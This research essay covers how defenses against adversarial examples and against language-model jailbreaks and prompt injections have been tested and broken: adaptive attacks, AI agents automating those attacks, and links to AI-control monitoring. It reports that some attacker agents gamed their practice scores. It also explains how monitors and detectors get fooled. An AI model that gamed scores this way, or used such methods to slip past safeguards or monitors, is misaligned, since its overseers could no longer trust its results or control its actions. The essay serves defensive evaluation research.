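Two bad evaluations passed the test. The evaluation of EMPIR, the defense in which networks of different numerical precision vote, used a working attack but gave it the wrong label. The attack pushed each picture away from the label the network predicted rather than the true one, so when the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't detect this mistake because the modified model always labels the original picture correctly, so the predicted and true labels match. The other evaluation passed because its test was too easy. Random search found the planted example more than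 75% of the time.

For four of the thirteen defenses, even the later attack that broke the defense failed the test. An attack can therefore fail the test and still break a defense, though a better attack may exist. All thirteen defenses were weak, so these results show little about how often a good evaluation of a strong defense would fail the test.

The test makes it easier to challenge a claim that a defense works. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A mathematician can reject a proof by pointing to a mistake in it, without proving the theorem false. But critics of a defense have usually had to break it before anyone accepted that its evaluation was bad.

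### AutoAttack

Planting examples and designing an adaptive attack both take work for each new defense. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks designed so that anyone can run it without choosing any settings. A defense fails on a picture if any of the four attacks succeeds.

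Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. They start with a step size of twice epsilon and check their progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step size and return to the best image found so far.

One version uses the usual loss. Croce and Hein designed another loss for the second version, to get around the problem that made distillation look strong. Its basic form is

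$$\text{loss}=-\frac{z_y-z_r}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

The numerator is the lead of the correct category $y$ over its closest rival $r$. The denominator is the gap between the highest score, $z_{(1)}$, and the third-highest, $z_{(3)}$. If the correct category scores 10 and the next two score 7 and 4, the loss is −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes neither the network's decision nor this loss, but it makes the gradient of the usual loss round to zero. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 79.67% under the attack with the usual loss and 41.16% under the attack that used the new loss and targeted nine wrong labels in turn.

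The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. Each attack does badly against some defenses. On at least one model, the attack with the usual loss left accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best of the four did. The corresponding gaps were 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for the attack with the new loss.

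Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without randomness. It gave lower accuracy than the designers had reported for every model but one, where the difference was 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. It also lowered every reported figure for the randomized models they tested. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses and didn't claim it was the strongest possible attack.

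k-Winners-Take-All shows why they were right to be careful. FAB left one such network at 79.28%, exactly its accuracy on unaltered pictures. The better of the two gradient-descent attacks reduced accuracy to 32.34%, and the black-box Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%, which is the second warning sign. The whole suite together reached 18.50%. Thirty restarts of Square Attack and one of the gradient attack later brought it down to 7.40%.

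### RobustBench and defenses that fit the test

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank models. Croce and colleagues restricted which models could enter because no standard test works for every model. A model must generally have nonzero gradients, give the same answer every time, and classify pictures without running an optimization process. These rules exclude most of the designs that produce obfuscated gradients. The leaderboard also marks a result as potentially unreliable when Square Attack does better than the gradient-based attacks.

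On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench rose from 44.04% in 2018 to 66.56% in early 2021. It then rose only about seven points in three years, to 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. The 2024 model trained on 300 million synthetic pictures, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. For about 20% of the test pictures, the model still classifies the unaltered picture correctly but gets it wrong under attack.

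As of April 2026, the leaderboard had no entry from after 2024. In July, Bunzel counted 98 robust models on this track, and the newest was also from 2024. Progress may have stopped, or researchers may have stopped submitting models. These robust models are also less accurate on unaltered pictures, on average by 12.01 percentage points compared with the best undefended model and by 7.59 points compared with undefended models of the same or similar design.

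A standard test also encourages designers to build defenses that do well on that test. Three entries on RobustBench add a component to a robust model already on the list. MeanSparse, used in two of them, removes small variations in a network's features. The third adds a neural ODE, a kind of layer that treats classification as a process over time. In each case, AutoAttack measured an improvement that disappeared when someone attacked the new component specifically.

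| Added component | Original model | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the first-place model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE, on a 2021 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The better attacks on MeanSparse used BPDA. The attack on the neural ODE model included adversarial examples made on the original model, which lacks the extra layer. All three models scored slightly below the ones they were meant to improve on. That doesn't prove that the added components do harm, since the original models may not have been attacked as carefully. RobustBench marks the neural ODE result as potentially unreliable, but not the MeanSparse results.

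These three and k-Winners-Take-All are the only entries, out of 98, whose best known accuracy is more than one point below their AutoAttack score. But the leaderboard can list a better attack only if someone has tried one, and it lists none for most entries.

A defense's score can overstate its robustness even if nobody cheats. AutoAttack is public, so a designer can run it on fifty variants of a defense and publish the one with the highest score. That variant may resist more changes, or it may just happen to interfere with one of AutoAttack's four searches. Ranking models by the same score then moves any overestimated ones toward the top. Croce and colleagues expected defenses to adapt to AutoAttack, so they asked other researchers to submit adaptive attacks on the models in the leaderboard.

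## Who attacks a defense, and what they need

An outsider who wants to attack a defense has to get it running first, and in 2018 that took most of the time. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested the nine ICLR defenses, only four had complete code online. They wrote their own versions of the others, which took five times as long as the attacks, according to Carlini and colleagues. A rebuilt defense may also differ from the original. For PixelDefend, Athalye and colleagues used a newer generative model than the designers had, because a trained copy was available.

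In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues ask designers to release their code and their trained model. An eight-page conference paper rarely has room for every detail, so they treat the code as the definitive description of the defense. The released model should be the one that produced the published results, so that others can compare their results with it. They also want a single command that runs the whole defense on one image. Designers seldom write one because they want to process thousands of images quickly, but an attacker first needs a simple version that is certainly correct.

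By 2020, the teams behind all thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested had published their code or supplied it on request. But published code stops working over time, and Carlini and colleagues gave up on most of the defenses they collected for their 2025 benchmark after a few hours' work. They add that this doesn't make the papers wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues also wrote to every team before submitting their paper and offered to share the attack code or the altered pictures. They called this responsible disclosure, a term from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor first so that the vendor can fix it. A research prototype has few users to protect, so the main benefit here is accuracy, because designers can catch an attacker's mistake. They can easily check a break by running the altered picture through the original model, looking at the label,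 and measuring the distance from the original picture.

Such exchanges can also clarify what a break covers. In their acknowledgements, Athalye and colleagues thank people behind five of the seven defenses that relied on obfuscated gradients. One of the five rebuilds each image from patches of clean images. Its designers replied that it might be stronger against an attacker who didn't know exactly how the rebuilding worked, and Athalye and colleagues reported this in a footnote.

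### The 2017 competition

These attackers volunteered and picked their own targets. In 2017 Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, ran a contest for the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) to recruit both attackers and defenders. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) argue that a designer's own attacks are never enough to show that a defense works, and that proofs are hard to obtain. A contest between independent teams who all want to win is less conclusive than a proof but better than a designer's own test.

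Teams entered programs in three tracks: attacks aimed at any wrong label, attacks aimed at a specified wrong label, and defenses. The attack programs could neither see the defenses nor query them. The organizers ran each attack on 5,000 secret photographs and trimmed the changes to a limit of 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, drawn at random for each batch of 100. They then gave the altered photographs to every defense. A defense $d$ scored

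$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[d(a(I_k))=y_k\right],$$

where $A$ is the set of attacks, $N$ is the number of photographs, $a(I_k)$ is the altered version of photograph $k$, and $y_k$ is its correct label.

This score is an average over attacks, so weak attacks raise it. Teams entered 156 attacks. The organizers excluded any that did not process all the pictures, and the published totals imply that 145 counted. A defense that got every picture right under 140 of those attacks and every picture wrong under the other five would have scored 96.6%, higher than the winner.

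After the contest, the organizers also worked out each defense's accuracy under the single attack that hurt it most.

| Defense | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned noise remover (team TSAIL) | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Entry by Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organizers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

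If the organizers had ranked each defense by its score against the attack that worked best on it, the 24th-place entry would have won. Even the figures in the last column are probably too high, because each comes from applying one attack to all 5,000 photographs instead of choosing the best attack for each photograph.

An attacker who can't see the defense has to guess what it is. TSAIL also won both attack tracks. Its attack aimed at any wrong label altered each picture to fool eight known networks at once, in the hope that the result would fool an unknown one too. That search could not adapt to a noise remover or to random resizing. Both sides submitted by the same deadline, so neither could respond to the other's entries. Kurakin and colleagues themselves say that defenses which clean up the picture fail once the attacker knows about them.

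Cryptography competitions let attackers study a design before they attack it. When NIST, the US standards agency, chose the Advanced Encryption Standard between 1997 and 2000, it published the designs of fifteen candidate ciphers and gave everyone, including rival teams, about two years to attack them. One good attack could eliminate a cipher, however many others had failed. Even this process can miss a flaw for a long time. SIKE, a candidate in a later NIST competition, survived more than four years of public study before two researchers broke it in 2022 with an ordinary computer.

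### Attackers that are AI systems

Few people are good at attacking defenses, so it matters whether software can do it. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Their evidence was that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses, so each one had to be studied separately, but they didn't consider that a language model might do the studying.

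AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, tests whether an AI agent can break defenses against adversarial examples. The agent, a language model that can run code and act on the results, gets a defense's source code, a working version of the classifier, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how much it can change them. The attack succeeds if the agent stays within that limit and the classifier's accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The benchmark includes 51 real implementations, from the 46 papers whose code ran, and 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, whose designers had rewritten known defenses to be short and easy to read.

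| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The first and third models did about equally well on the exercises, which use tidy code. On real code, Carlini and colleagues found that Opus 4 broke more than twice as many defenses, a difference that testing only on the exercises would not have shown.

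Much of the trouble with real code was in getting it to run rather than in attacking it. The agent worked in four steps: run the defended model, make it differentiable, check that a single gradient step helps, and build an iterative attack. Sonnet 3.7 failed on 40 of the 51 real defenses. In 20 of those cases it never got the model running in a usable form, in nine it couldn't get a gradient, in nine the gradient was useless, and in two only the last step failed. Once, it replaced a difficult step with an invented gradient that just added up the picture's pixels. None of the models in the original tests broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

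The gradient failures are closer to what Tramèr and colleagues meant. When a defense's obfuscated gradients pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the fix.

A perfect attacker wouldn't score 100% on this benchmark, because some of the defenses use adversarial training, and the agent fails if a network keeps more than half its accuracy, even if no attack could do better. Some scores could be too high, since the models may have read published breaks of some defenses in training. That probably made little difference, because giving an agent the attack paper didn't significantly improve its results.

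The models in that table are old. The newest model in the benchmark's public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Sonnet 3.7, and there seems to be no published run with a 2026 model. Results on other targets suggest that a 2026 model would do much better. In *ExploitGym*, a test on real software vulnerabilities, Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of them and GPT-5.5 for 120. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates attacks fitted to a given defense of a language-model agent. These attacks had some success against four of five defenses that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks.

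*Claudini* (2026) had agents invent new attack methods. An agent started with more than 30 published methods for attacking language models, wrote a new one, tested it and repeated the cycle about a hundred times. Against a safety filter, the best method Claude Opus 4.6 wrote succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best existing method. The agents had never practiced on a model that was trained to resist attacks, but their best methods succeeded against it every time, compared with 82% for the best older method after automatic tuning.

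Most of the gain came from recombining and tuning known ideas. The agents also needed watching, because one of them ran out of real improvements and began to game its practice score by making the attack text longer than the rules allowed. *Claudini* proposes attacks developed by agents as the minimum that any new defense should survive. That seems reasonable, but both targets had gradients that ordinary attacks could already use, so the agents never had to work out why a gradient was missing.

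The 2020 claim still holds for fixed procedures such as AutoAttack, which overstates the robustness of defenses such as MeanSparse. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) nonetheless describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. The claim no longer holds if it means that a person has to fit the attack to the defense. Agents broke more than a third of the real defenses in 2025, and half of Sonnet 3.7's failures were software problems of a kind that newer models handle far better. It is less clear how often a current agent can diagnose an unfamiliar defense. The original runs cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, so finding out shouldn't be expensive. Nasr and colleagues, who ran a 2025 contest in which people attacked language-model defenses, recommend continuing to use human attackers.

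### When openness helps the attacker

Publishing a research classifier for tiny photographs endangers nobody, but a company that publishes its malware filter gives malware writers a copy to practice on. They can search it for weaknesses for as long as they like, and the company sees only the finished attack. Publishing a safeguard against an AI model carries a further risk, because the description may end up in that model's training data.

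The 2017 competition suggests that secrecy protects a defense well against the typical attacker but poorly against the best one. Random resizing and padding kept 92.4% accuracy on average against attackers who had never seen it, but one of their attacks made it misclassify about three pictures in four. Another made the winning entry misclassify nearly nine in ten. When Athalye and colleagues attacked random resizing and padding knowing how it worked, the same method's accuracy fell to zero.

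*Claudini* defends open publication by arguing that the weaknesses exist anyway, so silence helps only the attackers who would have found them. Its own experiments suggest this is too simple. Opus 4.6 reduced the loss it was minimizing to 0.12 when it had the full library of published attacks, but only to 2.12 when it started with one of them, even though it could search the internet. Published attacks clearly help attackers, human or not. The better argument for publication is that defenders gain more than attackers do, which is plausible where a defender can replace a broken safeguard quickly.

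But a company can test its defense against an informed attacker without making the details public. Kerckhoffs's principle, as Carlini and colleagues apply it, concerns what the attacker in the test knows. The company can give its code and weights to a few trusted outsiders, keep them secret from everyone else, and treat the secrecy as extra protection that its robustness claim doesn't depend on.

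Similar arrangements already exist for testing what AI models can do. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran GPT-5.5 and Mythos through a 32-step simulated attack on a company, although the public couldn't use either model's full hacking abilities. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs and Mythos in three.

Some outside checks involve much less access. For ExploitBench, another test of hacking ability, Anthropic ran its own models and gave all the results and transcripts to the benchmark's designers, who verified them. This kind of check can catch misreporting. In a safeguard test, it would be much less likely to catch a weak attack, because people who only read transcripts can't try attacks the company didn't think of. Trusted testers with full access can try them, but the company usually chooses the testers,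 and AI-Guardian's designers probably wouldn't have chosen Carlini.

Under delayed release, a company replaces a safeguard and then publishes the old one, along with whatever broke it, so that uninvited critics can eventually study it. Outsiders are then always studying an earlier version, and if the new safeguard shares the old one's design, the publication may also show attackers how to break the new one.

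A company can also offer a bounty for a working break, which would pay for work that earns researchers little credit. But if the bounty hunters see only the system's outputs, they know little more about the safeguard than the attackers of 2017 did. If nobody claims the bounty, the safeguard may be strong, or the bounty may be too small.

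## The same mistakes in defenses for language models

By 2020, nearly every team that proposed an image defense had tried an adaptive attack on it. Many researchers stopped doing this when they turned to language models. Nasr and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that adaptive testing was worse for language models than it had been for images a decade earlier.

They looked at defenses against two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its developer forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that the model reads while it works for someone else, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection is most dangerous when the model is an agent, because agents can send messages and change files.

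Designers often tested these defenses on static test sets, which are fixed lists of attacks that once worked against earlier models but were not written to beat the new defense. Many designers also build their defense from examples of known attacks, so a good score may only mean that the defense recognizes familiar ones.

### Twelve defenses and four attackers

Nasr and colleagues chose twelve defenses of four types. Three add wording to the model's prompt, three retrain the model on examples of attacks, and four put a separate detector before or after the model. The other two rely on a secret. One of them, Data Sentinel, asks a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails.

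The attacks used four existing approaches: gradient search, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, evolutionary search, and human attackers. Each repeatedly proposes attacks, scores the results, and revises the best attempts. In the evolutionary search, one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another scored the outcomes from 1 to 10, and the search ran for at most 800 queries. The reinforcement-learning attacker got five tries per session against the real defense, and training then adjusted its weights to favor whatever had scored well.

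The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model retrained to resist prompt injection, rose from 2% to 96%. Spotlighting, which marks the text the model should trust, let through as few as 1% of static attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop jailbreaks, failed every time.

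Most of the prompt-injection results come from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which software checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. The table shows seven defenses on two models.

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search success, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
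| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard detector | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard detector | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor detector | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so even a worthless defense would have had a 0% attack success rate in that test. The adaptive search, however, succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time.

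PIGuard did best of the four detectors, at 71%, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, compared with 74% without it. A detector can always stop more attacks by flagging more inputs of every kind. Some defenses seemed to help GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search budget would break those defenses on GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible, but they didn't show it.

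MELON, the other defense that relies on a secret, runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless substitute, and raises an alarm if the same actions appear in both runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defense and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked, so secrecy lowered the attack's success rate by about 19 percentage points.

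The human attackers came from a contest with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. The organizers didn't tell them which defense they faced, or whether there was one. People and the search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defense. The search succeeded on 69% of them, and for every combination at least one person succeeded, but this compares the combined results of many people with a single run of a program. Of the three people who tried all 29, one succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and a 2026 model might close the gap.

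### Testing since the twelve breaks

Some recent work again tests defenses with adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best static and the best adaptive attack on each of several defenses. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These gaps are much smaller than those in the 2025 results, perhaps because the attacks were general-purpose procedures that had access only to outcomes.

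JBShield, a jailbreak detector, measures two signals inside the model and flags a jailbreak only when both are high. Its designers reported that no attacks got through in some settings. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) wrote an attack that lowered one of the signals and succeeded up to 53.4% of the time. They then built a replacement and, as image researchers recommend, attacked it with full knowledge of its design. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. Nobody else seems to have tried to break the replacement yet.

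*RAISED* (2026) describes a defense against prompt injection and claims robustness only to static attacks. Its designers also tried an adaptive attack, which trains an attacker by rewarding it for success, but in most configurations the reward was always zero, so the attacker had nothing to learn from. Goodfellow's staircase stalled gradient attacks in much the same way. The designers rightly say that this failure isn't evidence of robustness. But their claim doesn't cover adaptive attackers, the ones users should worry about most.

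### Why text is harder to test

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that security problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problems were. An image attack succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label, but no such test exists for whether text is "harmful". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that in June 2026 a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. There was no agreed measure to settle the dispute.

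Attacks on language models also have no epsilon, the limit on how much an attacker may change an input. A model should refuse to help build a weapon however the user words the request, so an attacker may use any text. Without a limit, researchers have trouble comparing defenses, and they can't rely on a proof like the one for randomized smoothing, which holds only within a certain distance of the original input.

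Gradients are less useful too. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can't adjust a token slightly, like a color value, but can only replace it with another. The gradient describes tiny changes, so it is a poor guide to a whole replacement. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the best-known gradient attack on language models, searches for added tokens $x$ that solve

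$$\min_{x}\ -\log p_\theta(y\mid q\oplus x).$$

Here $q$ is the forbidden request, $q\oplus x$ is the request with the extra tokens attached, and $y$ is a compliant opening to the model's answer. At each step the attack uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. According to Nasr and colleagues, tuning 20 tokens takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries. The guacamole attack took 100 steps. The objective is also only a proxy for a harmful answer, since a model can open with a compliant phrase and then write nothing harmful.

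Human attackers often do better than automated searches, but they are expensive and their skill varies from group to group. Designers of text defenses may also have no strong automated attack to run, whereas designers of image defenses could run one overnight. These difficulties probably explain much of the return to static test sets.

Companies also change their models without notice, so an attack that worked last month may fail today for reasons nobody outside the company can determine. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, found no single protocol that all leading developers follow. Developers use different judges and allow different numbers of attempts. The number of attempts alone can change a result greatly. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred independent tries.

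### Judges that make mistakes

Evaluators commonly ask another language model to judge whether an output is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with people. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and kept the outputs that one judge had flagged as harmful. People then labeled 6,642 of these outputs and rated 5,205 (78%) harmless. On a balanced sample of the same outputs, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. Because the study kept only flagged outputs, its sample is full of hard cases, and judges would probably do better on ordinary text.

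Measured robust accuracy on images is always an upper bound, but a faulty judge can push a result either way. If it misses real harm, the defense looks too strong, and if it flags harmless text, the attack does. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for the false alarms by multiplying:

$$\text{corrected success rate}=\text{reported success rate}\times\text{precision}$$

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that really are harmful. Correcting for the 22% precision in this sample would reduce a reported success rate of 90% to about 20%. The correction affects an attack called Best-of-N the most, because it tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and so gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks and the lowest corrected one. The study can't correct for harm that judges miss, because people labeled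 only flagged outputs.

Rando and colleagues point out that a defense may also score almost perfectly if its filter resembles the judge, because the filter removes what the judge would have flagged and lets through what the judge would have missed.

Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, so errors in judging don't explain the twelve breaks. The check was needed because one of their trained attackers had found a way to raise its score without meaningfully breaking the defense.

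### Making attacks more expensive

Companies that deploy safeguards usually claim less than image researchers did. They say that their safeguards make attacks take more work, which can be true even if someone eventually breaks them. In December 2025, UK AISI reported a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The UK government described this as a rise from minutes to several hours, and said the institute could still bypass every system it tested. In 2026, the institute's team got hacking tips out of the newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

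Several hours of expert work will deter a casual user. But the effort required can fall quickly once someone automates the work. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most or all forbidden questions in some area, so an attacker has to find it only once.

The best public figures on a deployed safeguard are for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, models trained on written rules to block dangerous exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 people had more than 300,000 chats with a protected model. Four teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

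*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests of four versions, each with eight forbidden questions. The paper calls an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
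|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production version refused only 0.05% of real traffic, so it didn't get this result by blocking everything. The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it. Still, one vulnerability is a small number to draw conclusions from. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If attempts were independent and the attackers equally good, the chance of finding one or none would be

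$$e^{-3.7}(1+3.7)\approx 0.12.$$

So even if the production version were no better than the old one, a result this good would occur about one time in eight.

The zero for the two-stage version was misleading. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Motivated people had missed these jailbreaks in hundreds of thousands of attempts. Anthropic itself says that no AI system on the market has a perfectly robust defense.

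OpenAI has run bounties of this kind since at least July 2025, when it offered its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025). A year later, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned the series into a permanent private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants sign a nondisclosure agreement, which in the April 2026 round covered all prompts and findings (OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how many people tried or how close they came.

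Some testers get much better access. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could attack parts of the system separately. This access comes close to meeting Kerckhoffs's principle. OpenAI also replays old jailbreaks against new models and adds new automated attacks, as it explains for GPT-6 Astra. Replaying old attacks is a good use of a static test set because it shows whether an old weakness has come back.

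Unlike the designer of a published image defense, a company can keep responding to attacks. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) found that adaptive attackers defeated two fixed jailbreak defenses, and proposed defenses that keep learning. That may help in practice, but it makes testing harder, because testers need a new adaptive attack each time the defense changes.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

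Other designs assume that someone will fool the model, so they restrict what can happen next. In a plan-then-execute system, such as CaMeL, a model decides on its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Suppose a user asks the system to summarize a report and email the summary to a colleague. The system fixes both steps and the recipient before it opens the report. Instructions planted in the report may spoil the summary, but they can't add a step or change the recipient.

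Nasr and colleagues left these systems out because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They also note that the approach suits a limited range of tasks. If the user asks the agent to do whatever the latest email says, the agent can't make a useful plan before reading the email.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups with an attacker that kept adapting over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A check in ordinary program code, which inspected each answer before the user saw it, let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks. The harm in that test was the release of particular secrets, which a program can look for, but nobody can write such a simple check for dangerous chemistry advice.

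These designs are better justified than the detectors were, because fixed rules in code are harder to get around than a classifier's judgment. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most of their results still come from static benchmarks, and compares their position to that of earlier prompt-injection defenses just before attackers broke them. Some designers have attacked their own systems, and CaMeL's designers showed that it can leak information through side channels. Independent attackers have yet to test these systems as thoroughly as they tested the twelve.

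### A closer precedent for AI control

The language-model results are a closer precedent for AI control than the image results. A control monitor reads an agent's messages, code and actions to decide whether something is wrong, as do the prompt-injection detectors and MELON. In both settings, the strongest attacker is a person or a capable model that learns from failed attempts, and no short formula can replace it.

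To attack Data Sentinel, Nasr and colleagues started with a model that had no safety training, so it wouldn't refuse. At first its scores were uniformly low. Midway through training it found a few attacks that partly worked, then improved quickly until it could reliably get past the defense. An evaluator who stopped while the scores were still low would have concluded that the defense was strong. In a control evaluation, someone training a red-team model against a monitor may see the same low scores at first.

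## Which of these norms AI control borrowed and which it reached on its own

Control researchers state what their safeguards should prevent, let a red team study those safeguards, and worry about whether the red team is good enough. Researchers working on image defenses learned to do the same after years of mistakes. The resemblance is some extra evidence that these norms are sound if control researchers worked them out for themselves from a different problem, but not if they copied them.

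A rough test can sort most of these norms. Control researchers borrowed a norm if they cite papers on adversarial examples in support of it. The norm has a common source if both fields took it from computer security. Control researchers reached it independently if they give their own reason for it and cite no such papers. Otherwise, they haven't adopted it, or the evidence doesn't settle the question.

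A missing citation is weak evidence of independence, though. Researchers rarely cite what they regard as common knowledge, and they pick up ideas from colleagues, talks and comments on drafts, none of which appear in a reference list. For example, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* cites many forum posts but no paper on how to test defenses against adversarial examples. Its reference list does include Florian Tramèr, but as a co-author of an international report on AI safety. Yet Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who co-wrote the safety cases paper, had co-written a paper two years earlier that cited work on testing such defenses.

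A citation also doesn't prove that a norm was borrowed, since someone may adopt a practice for their own reasons and add the reference afterwards. Here, "borrowed" means only that a paper credits the earlier work.

### People and projects in both fields

One early link is the contest proposed in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018). Five of the paper's six authors, including Nicholas Carlini and Ian Goodfellow, worked at Google Brain. The sixth was Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI.

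Defenders in the contest submit a program that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers may submit any picture, with no limit on the size of the perturbation, as long as a panel of people unanimously agrees that it clearly shows a bird or a bicycle. A single picture that the program confidently gets wrong breaks the defense. A program that always abstained would never make a mistake, so defenders must also get at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures right. The first defense to stay unbroken for 90 days after the organizers put a prize on it wins half the prize money.

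Attackers in the contest get the source code, the training code and the trained model. Brown and colleagues cite Athalye and colleagues' 2018 paper in support of this threat model. The organizers publish the attackers' pictures every week, and any new defense must withstand all the pictures published before it. They also planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks before the main contest. Brown and colleagues expected the warm-up to attract defenses that stopped only those three attacks, which was one of their reasons for wanting live attackers.

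These rules cover, in some form, seven of the eight norms in the table below. They lack a check on the attackers' skill, for which the organizers relied on prize money instead. The goal was also close to that of AI control. Brown and colleagues wanted a system that never makes a confident mistake on any input, and they let it abstain when unsure, much as a control system can hold back a suspicious action until a person reviews it.

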